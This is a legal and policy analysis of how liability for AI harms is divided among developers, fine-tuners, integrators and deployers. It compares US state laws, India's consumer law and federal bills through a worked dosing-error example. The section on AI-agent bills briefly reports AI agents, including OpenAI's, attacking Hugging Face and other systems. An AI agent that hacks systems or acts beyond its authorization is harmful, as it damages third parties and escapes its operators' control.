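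The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but the rule covers only discrimination. The bill applies to software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or give them a loan. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Section 6-1-1707 allows victims to sue both developers and deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws. For those claims, this settles the kind of question that Workday has disputed for years in California. The court must then allocate fault between the companies. If an applicant lost $100,000 and the court found the software vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%, the vendor's share would be $70,000.

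The section does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that already exists. Other law would therefore determine whether the applicant could collect the vendor's $70,000 from the employer. An earlier Colorado bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. The new law also gives companies no new way to shift part of the fault onto the victim.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used its product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The definition of a developer also leaves out many companies at the top of a chain. It excludes a company whose product someone else modified for a different use, and a company that did not actually know its component was part of a decision-making product. The maker of a general-purpose model could often rely on one of these exclusions. The second exclusion also gives component makers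 a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

The rule on indemnities is stricter. Neither a developer nor a deployer can use a contract to pass on liability for its own part in the discrimination, though both can insure against it. A large vendor therefore can't use its standard terms to undo the court's division of fault. Economic theory supports this approach if courts can tell who was careless.

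Victims can't sue over the law's other duties, such as a developer's duty to tell deployers about known limitations. The law creates no new private right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action.

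The patient in the dosing case could not use section 6-1-1707, because a wrong dose is not discrimination. A court would decide the patient's claim under existing law, and Colorado generally uses proportionate liability for injuries.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 is more general, covering every layer of a supply chain and any kind of harm. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, an excuse that Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat.

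The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defective product. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. A could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that B changed the model and C left out the check.

AB 316 stops companies from leaving blame with the machine, but it does not decide who should take the blame instead. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, mock jurors often moved such blame to the user or the victim, and AB 316 does not prevent a real jury from doing the same.

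### Joint liability in different states

How much a victim can collect also depends on the state. Suppose a jury finds a start-up 60% at fault and a large developer 40%, and the start-up has no money. The victim, who was not at fault, has lost $700,000 in medical bills and earnings and is owed another $300,000 for pain and suffering. The table shows how much the victim could collect under four states' general rules for negligence claims.

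| State | General rule | Victim can collect from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 |
| California | Joint and several for financial losses; proportionate for pain and suffering | $700,000 + 40% of $300,000 = $820,000 |
| Texas | Joint and several only for a defendant with more than 50% of the fault | $400,000 |
| Florida | Proportionate liability | $400,000 |

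If the jury had found the developer 51% at fault, the victim could have collected the full $1,000,000 in Texas but only $510,000 in Florida. According to Nguyen and colleagues, states with such thresholds most often set them at 50% or 51%. Exceptions apply to particular kinds of claim, and some states treat defective products differently from negligence.

A developer therefore has much more reason to check whether its customers can pay for the harm they cause if it expects lawsuits in Massachusetts than if it expects them in Florida.

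### India's Consumer Protection Act

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 has detailed rules for harm that passes through several businesses, though it was not written for AI. Consumers can claim compensation from a product's manufacturer, its seller or a company that services it. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or inadequate instructions. A seller is liable in narrower circumstances, for example if it modified the product and the change was a substantial factor in the harm.

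A seller can also be liable if nobody can identify the manufacturer or enforce an order against it in India. This helps consumers whose products contain foreign technology, because someone who bought an AI device from an Indian shop might be able to claim from the shop instead.

How the Act applies to software is less clear. Its definition of a product refers to goods in solid, liquid or gaseous form, which fits a talking toy much better than an online model, so a claimant might have to treat the software as a service instead. In the dosing case, the patient bought nothing from A or B, so it would be easier to claim against D for deficient medical care, as long as D charged for its services.

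Even if A's model counted as a product, A would argue that its technical document had warned B. Under the Act's exception for components, a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn the injured person if it gave the necessary warnings to the company that bought the component. A similar exception covers products that only experts may use, if the manufacturer took reasonable steps to warn the experts. C might have relied on this exception if it had told the clinic's staff about unit errors. Neither exception protects a company from a claim that its design was defective.

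## Proposed liability rules, compared on one case

Under current laws, the patient in the dosing case could recover the whole loss in one place and much less in another. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed further rules, and applying each to the same injury makes them easier to compare.

### What the patient would recover

Suppose a court finds that A, B, C and D were all at fault and the patient was not. C has the largest share because it left out the cheapest check. A can pay any sum and B has $50,000, as before. To show what happens when several companies run short of money, suppose that C can now pay only $200,000 and D only $500,000.

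| Party | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Can pay | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | 20% | $200,000 | Any sum | $0 |
| B, fine-tuner | 25% | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| C, integrator | 40% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| D, deployer | 15% | $150,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The next table shows, in thousands of dollars, what each party ends up paying under five rules. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects everything from A, which then recovers what it can from the others. In the last row, C must indemnify A.

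| Rule | A | B | C | D | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 200 | 50 | 200 | 150 | **600** |
| Joint and several liability | 600 | 50 | 200 | 150 | **1,000** |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | 200 | 50 | 200 | 150 | **600** |
| Liability of the deployer alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | **500** |
| Strict liability of the developer alone | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | **1,000** |

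Under proportionate liability, the patient goes without the $400,000 that B and C can't pay. Joint and several liability moves that $400,000 to A, which then pays three times its own share. Some American states instead divide unpaid shares among the parties that can pay, in proportion to their fault. A and D would split the $400,000 in the ratio 20 to 15, so A would pay about $429,000 in total and D about $321,000.

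The 50% threshold makes no difference here, because no party passes it. It would make no difference even if C had 51% of the fault, because C would owe the whole loss but have only $200,000. Thresholds also work against victims when the supply chain is long. If A, B and C were one company with A's money, that company would have 85% of the fault and the patient would recover the whole loss. Dividing the same work among three companies costs the patient $400,000 under both this rule and proportionate liability.

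C loses all its money under every rule in the table except the one that holds only the deployer liable. The choice among the other four rules affects A, D and the patient, but a single large claim would deter C equally under any of them. To make C more careful, lawmakers would have to ensure that it can pay, or give another company a reason to supervise it.

The four tests of a rule are whether the victim is compensated, whether the cost reaches a party that could have prevented the harm, whether the victim can prove the necessary facts, and whether the victim has one clear party to approach.

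### Strict liability for developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for developers whose models pose extreme risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a negligence rule works poorly for such models because nobody yet knows which precautions would make them safe. A victim would struggle to name the precaution a careful developer would have taken. Under strict liability, the developer has to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and it usually knows more about its model than a court does.

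The largest disasters raise another problem, because no developer could pay for them afterwards. Weil would charge developers for these risks through smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

$10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million.

If the developer can expect ten smaller accidents of the same kind, courts could award an extra $10 million in punitive damages for each one. The developer would then pay for the risk even if the disaster never happened. But a court would have to estimate the disaster's probability, which nobody can measure well. If the true chance were one in a million, the developer would pay ten times too much. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes first.

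A wrong dose is not an extreme risk, so this part of Weil's proposal would not help the patient. In September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended to a Senate subcommittee that developers and deployers be strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). That rule would not cover the dosing case either, because it is limited to cyber incidents.

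If lawmakers made all developers strictly liable, A would pay the patient in full. The patient would have to show that the model was defective and caused the injury, but not that A had been careless. Much of the cost would fall on A, which could have fixed the unit errors. A would also have a reason to supervise its customers, for example by refusing to supply dosing applications that lack a check. But the patient would first have to find out that A had trained the model.

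Critics worry that strict liability makes developers too cautious. A developer pays for the injuries its product causes but may receive little of the value of preventing others. Suppose a dosing application prevents $10 million of injuries a year, causes $1 million and earns its maker a profit of $800,000 before damages. If the maker had to pay the full $1 million, it would withdraw the application, although patients are far better off with it. Clinics might pay more to keep it, because they would otherwise be liable for some of the errors it prevents. But they would not pay for benefits that go only to patients, so the critics' worry is partly justified for products much safer than what they replace.

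The objection is stronger for open-source developers. A volunteer who gives a model away earns nothing from it and can't raise its price to cover damages. Weil's proposal focuses on extreme risks, so it would not affect most volunteers, because few could afford to train a model that poses such risks. It would still apply to a large company that releases one for free.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests that adequate warnings could move responsibility from a model's developer to the people who deploy and use it, without stifling open-source work. This is fair to the developer if the deployer can act on the warning, but it doesn't help the victim if the deployer has no money to pay compensation.

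### Treating an AI agent as its deployer's agent

Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for errors by the writers it hires, and contracts signed by its human agents bind it. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with software even when the software was worse.

The rule is easy to use because the patient knows D's name and does not have to find out who trained the model. In the dosing case it changes little, because D is already liable for the nurse. It would matter more if the software had ordered and released the drug itself, because then no employee of D would have been careless.

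The rule does not exempt developers, and a court could combine it with claims against them. But if D alone were liable, the patient would recover only $500,000. D could have enforced its own checks or bought a safer product, but it could not have repaired the model. C or A would pay only if D could claim money back from them, and a standard contract might limit D's claim against C to a year's fees.

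It can also be unclear who deploys an agent. Schneier mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that shop for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. If the customer counts as the deployer, the rule would make the customer pay for the mistake. Lawmakers would need to specify that a company running an agent for consumers is the deployer, at least when the consumer gave a reasonable instruction.

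Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A registry could help an injured stranger identify who was running an agent, but the fiduciary duty would mainly protect the agent's client.

Schneier acknowledges that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. Losing such a use is not always bad. If software saves a clinic $30,000 a year but causes an expected $50,000 a year in injuries to patients, the clinic should stop using it. Making the clinic pay for those injuries gives it a reason to stop.

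### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower change. They would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable, even in states that otherwise use proportionate liability. Their experiment with mock jurors suggested that people often shift an AI system's share of the blame to the user or the victim. Joint liability would protect the victim if the blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not if it shifts to the victim, because the court would normally still deduct the victim's share from the damages.

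The effect on the dosing case depends on what "deploying" means. Suppose it covers D but not A, B or C, which owe only their own shares. D then owes the whole loss but can pay $500,000. With the others' payments, the patient recovers

$200,000 + $50,000 + $200,000 + $500,000 = $950,000.

That is $350,000 more than under proportionate liability, and all of it comes from D, which had the smallest share of the fault. If "deploying" also covered a company that offers a model to other businesses, A could be jointly liable too, and the patient would recover the full sum. A would then cover much of what B and C could not pay.

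The patient would have to prove carelessness by only one party that could pay. Because the nurse broke a written rule, the patient could sue D first and leave the companies to argue about fine-tuning among themselves. A clinic might respond by refusing to use AI at all or, more usefully, by asking suppliers for proof of insurance.

### Compensation funds

A fund could pay the patient without deciding which company was most at fault. Hilbert suggests three American models for supply chains in which each company's contribution is hard to prove:

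- The Superfund law makes companies that contributed to pollution pay for cleaning it up.
- A tax on every dose of vaccine pays for a fund that compensates people with vaccine injuries.
- Operators of nuclear plants must take part in a shared insurance pool.

Superfund is closer to joint liability than to an ordinary compensation fund. Hilbert describes each polluter as liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Courts have often gone further and held one polluter liable for the whole clean-up unless it could show a reasonable basis for dividing the cost. In the dosing case, this rule would require A and B to prove how much B's training had worsened the unit errors. They have both versions of the model and can test them more easily than the patient can.

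The vaccine fund is more useful to someone who needs money quickly. Hilbert reports that about 60% of its awards are settlements, which the government pays without deciding whether a vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could similarly use presumptions about causation. The patient would still need some evidence that the injury came from the wrong dose, but would not have to trace the error through A, B and C.

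Suppose dosing applications calculate 50 million doses a year and cause 20 injuries, each requiring $1,000,000 in compensation. A levy of 40 cents a dose would raise the $20 million needed. But if every company pays the same 40 cents, C saves nothing by adding a check against the prescribing table. If the check prevents nine injuries in ten, a levy based on risk would be about 4 cents a dose for an application that has it. The levy can make companies more careful only if the fund can identify which applications are safer.

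A fund that never investigates may also leave dangerous products in use, because nobody would have to examine A's test results or ask why C had left out the check. Hilbert presents pooled funds as a complement to fault-based liability. The fund could pay the patient first and then sue the companies responsible, so the patient would have one party to approach and careless companies could still be held liable.

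Nuclear pooling would be harder to copy for the whole AI industry because a country has few nuclear operators and licenses all of them, while thousands of businesses fine-tune models. A pool of only the largest developers would be easier to run, but they would have to pay for some accidents that began with companies they had never heard of.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require liability insurance for the most advanced models. If a similar rule for companies lower in the chain required B to carry at least $250,000 of cover and C at least $400,000, the patient in the dosing case would recover everything even under proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, A could recover all of the others' shares and would end up paying only its own $200,000.

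Insurance can also give C an incentive to prevent injuries even when it has little money to lose. Suppose 500 clinics use C's application and, in total, have one injury like the patient's each year. C's share is $400,000, or $800 per clinic. A check that prevented nine in ten of these injuries would reduce the $800 to $80. An insurer that charged less for an application with the check would give C a reason to add it.

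At those prices, insurance would hardly drive C out of business, since C charges D $60,000 a year. But the example assumes the insurer knows the risk. An insurer with no record of claims might charge B much more than the true expected cost of claims against it, or refuse to cover it. Some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary policies. Good small companies could leave the market along with dangerous ones.

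Lawmakers could limit the damage by requiring insurance only for uses that can cause serious injury, so a company that fine-tunes a model to write advertisements would not need it. Lawmakers could also exempt volunteers who publish models and instead require insurance from the businesses that sell products built with them. C would then need enough insurance to cover faults in a free model, which would give it a reason to test that model carefully.

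### Protection from suit in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, wants developers to face fewer lawsuits if they publish more about their products. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect them from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish:

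- a model card, covering matters such as training data, test results and limitations
- the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, apart from trade secrets unrelated to safety.

It would also have to give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known faults and suitable uses.

The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and objects that liability standards differ from state to state. The bill assumes that professionals who know a tool's limits can guard against its errors. This is reasonable for a lawyer checking whether a case exists, but less so for a nurse on a crowded ward, who can't study documents from three companies before giving a drug.

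The bill's definition of "developer" is broad enough to include A, B and C, but in the dosing case all three might fail to qualify for its protection. A's warning was in one passage of a long technical document, so it was hardly conspicuous. B and C had published nothing about the unit errors. The patient could also argue that the nurse did not exercise the independent professional judgement that the bill's definition of a professional requires.

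If A did qualify and the others owed only their own shares, the patient would recover $400,000 instead of $600,000. If B and C also qualified, the patient would recover only D's $150,000. The immunity would therefore weaken claims against the companies that could have changed the product.

The bill also defines an "error" to include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Negligence law would normally hold a developer liable for harm it could foresee and reasonably prevent, but the bill would remove that liability if the developer had published the required documents.

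A developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly. It would also have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, and could lose the immunity if missing that deadline caused a later injury. These rules would reward a company for telling customers about faults, whereas in a lawsuit plaintiffs can use a company's own test results against it. But once A had properly disclosed the unit errors, the threat of a lawsuit would give it much less reason to fix them.

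A better rule might limit damages for companies that disclose faults, instead of removing their liability altogether. For example, a developer that had disclosed a fault could owe its own share of the loss but not the shares of insolvent companies. A would then pay $200,000 in the dosing case, so it would still save money by preventing such injuries.

Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but it had not been voted into law by then.

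### The rules on four questions

The table shows how the main rules and proposals do on the four tests. The results for compulsory insurance assume proportionate liability and enough cover for each company's share.

| Rule | Patient recovers | Whom the cost reaches | What the patient must prove | Whom the patient approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $600,000 | Every company at fault, up to what it can pay | Fault by each company | All four |
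| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Every company at fault, with A covering for B and C | Fault by one company that can pay | A; D could pay only half |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | $600,000 | The same as under proportionate liability | Fault by each company | All four |
| Deployer alone | $500,000 | D, unless it can recover from others | The nurse's mistake | D |
| Developer alone, strictly liable | $1,000,000 | A, and C through its indemnity | A defect that caused the injury | A |
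| Careless deployers jointly liable | $950,000 | Every company at fault, with D covering for B and C | D's carelessness, and fault by the others | D first, then the others |
| Compensation fund | $1,000,000, unless the fund caps awards | Companies that pay the levy, whether careful or not | That the wrong dose probably caused the injury | The fund |
| Compulsory insurance | $1,000,000 | Every company at fault, through premiums | Fault by each company | All four |
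| Immunity for disclosure | $150,000 to $400,000 | D, and any company that failed to disclose | Fault, and a failure to disclose | D first |

Joint and several liability combined with compulsory insurance does best in the dosing case. The patient recovers full compensation by proving a case against only one company with enough money or cover. The companies then argue over how to split the cost, and each can pay its share. This depends on insurers being able to judge how risky B and C are. Where they can't, a fund could pay victims and recover what it can from the companies.

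The *AI Liability Report* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also calls for research into combining approaches to liability for AI agents. A combination that works for many medium-sized injuries may fail for a disaster whose losses exceed everyone's insurance, and Weil's punitive damages would be excessive for a product whose worst likely failure is one wrong dose.

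### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed liability bill in Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers and deployers in federal court. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

Under the bill, a victim could win against a developer by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict. The bill counts anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, and it treats fine-tuning as part of design. A, B and C could therefore all be developers.

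To prove a defective design, the patient would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would be easy to show against C, which could have compared doses with a prescribing table. It would be harder to show against A, because the patient would need to know how a developer can reduce unit errors. The bill helps the patient by letting a court infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects usually cause and was not due solely to other causes.

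A could not escape strict liability just by blaming B's training, because the unit errors also contributed to the injury. The bill protects a developer from liability for harm caused *solely* by a substantial modification that it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

D would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, and the nurse's failure to check a dose was neither. If a developer that could pay was in the lawsuit, the court would have to dismiss D from the federal claim on request. The patient could probably still sue D for malpractice under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

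D might have to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This protects victims and gives clinics a reason to buy from suppliers that can pay. It would also burden start-ups like C, because a cautious clinic would ask them for proof of insurance before buying. The rule might therefore create much of the same demand for insurance as a compulsory scheme, but without regulators deciding how much cover is enough.

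The bill was clearly drafted with one developer and one deployer in mind. It leaves unclear whether D should leave the case because A can pay or stay in it because B can't. Its rule on shared fault is also confusing because it mixes joint and several liability with proportionate liability. A developer and deployer that both contributed may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct".

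If courts used the same approach for A, B and C, the patient might recover $1,000,000 from them on one reading. On the other, the patient would recover $450,000 ($200,000 from A, $50,000 from B and $200,000 from C) and would have to seek the rest from D under state law. Congress could remove the uncertainty by stating whether a solvent company must cover an insolvent one's share.

The bill would stop developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or limit liability unreasonably. That could make a cap of 12 months' fees unenforceable. It would strengthen D's claim against C, but D could still recover only what C was able to pay.

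The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families in such cases, support the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the association's head as saying that victims should be able to seek justice as they can with any other product. The law center argues that the bill would protect children. Both groups know how hard these lawsuits are to bring, and both have members or staff who would bring more of them if the bill passed.

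Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The risk seems greatest for open-source developers. The bill doesn't exempt free software, and its strict liability covers distributing a defective product as well as selling one. An unpaid volunteer could face the same claim as A. Congress could avoid this by copying the EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software.

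The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the injury happened earlier, which National Law Review says may raise concerns about fairness and due process. Earlier victims would benefit, but the rule can't change how careful companies were before the law existed. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process.

### Bills about AI agents that cause harm

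In autumn 2026 several members of Congress turned to harm done by AI agents, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and companies disclosed other incidents. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and set different standards for the users and makers of agents. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises them as follows:

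| Party | When it would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator of an agent | It knows that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss |
| Developer of an agent | It knows or should know that the agent can hack, and fails to take reasonable precautions |

Both could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could prosecute them. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

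If a bank's agent broke into another company's systems, prosecutors could pursue both the bank and the developer. The developer would face a stricter standard because it would be liable for what it should have known. The stricter standard makes sense for general hacking ability, which a developer can test for before release. The bank may be better placed to notice its own agent behaving strangely, but its more lenient standard would give it some protection if it didn't look.

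Hawley compares agents to other products. He said at the September hearing that if a company recklessly makes an agent that shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Ohm told the same hearing that hacking laws can be hard to apply because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. A standard based on what a developer should have known would partly solve this.

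A prosecution doesn't necessarily compensate the victim, though. LaCasse reports that Ohm also proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers for their losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. Neither proposal would help the patient in the dosing case, which involved no cyberattack.

Several Republicans at the hearing said the United States must not fall behind China, and President Trump has urged restraint in regulating AI for the same reason. Liability would raise American developers' costs, but American courts can also hold foreign companies liable for products they sell in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent in the country to receive legal papers. American developers would therefore be at a disadvantage mainly in other countries, or if courts could not enforce their judgments against Chinese companies.

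Reports differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill had been introduced by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that it had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader draft bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party, such as the owner of a hacked website, has no contract with the developer and may never have used its product. The case for a right to sue is strongest for third parties because they can't protect themselves by bargaining with the developer.

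### Attempts to override state law

American victims mostly rely on state law when they sue for negligence or a defective product. A federal law that overrides state law could therefore leave them with no claim, unless it gives them a new one.

In 2025, Congress considered a broad override of state law, a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including liability rules, PYMNTS reported. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later proposals have usually combined an override with some federal duties.

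| Proposal | Stage | Federal duties | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 | Disclosure, for developers that want immunity | Blocks most state claims against developers that qualify |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Product liability | Overrides only conflicting law; states may protect victims more |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | A duty of care for developers and deployers | Overrides some state AI rules |
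| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits for large developers | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under discussion in September 2026 | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), published by the law firm, notes that the bill's stated goal is a single federal rulebook, but that a general savings clause may leave states substantial room to apply their ordinary laws. This matters to someone like the patient because a negligence claim doesn't depend on a special AI law.

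Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks or face penalties, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Audits and penalties might prevent some accidents, but they don't compensate the people harmed. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers think the draft is unlikely to pass.

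The Senate negotiators' draft would make companies responsible for designing safe products, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A federal duty of care could help victims if they can sue over a breach. If only the government can enforce it, victims would still need state law to recover their losses.

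The wording of an override is therefore as important as its length. A law that displaced only special rules about AI would remove California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous system, but a patient in California could still sue for negligence. A law that displaced every state claim arising from AI could remove the negligence claim too. Either law would give developers a single national rule. A narrower override could give them national standards for testing and disclosure without affecting whether the patient is compensated.

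The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.
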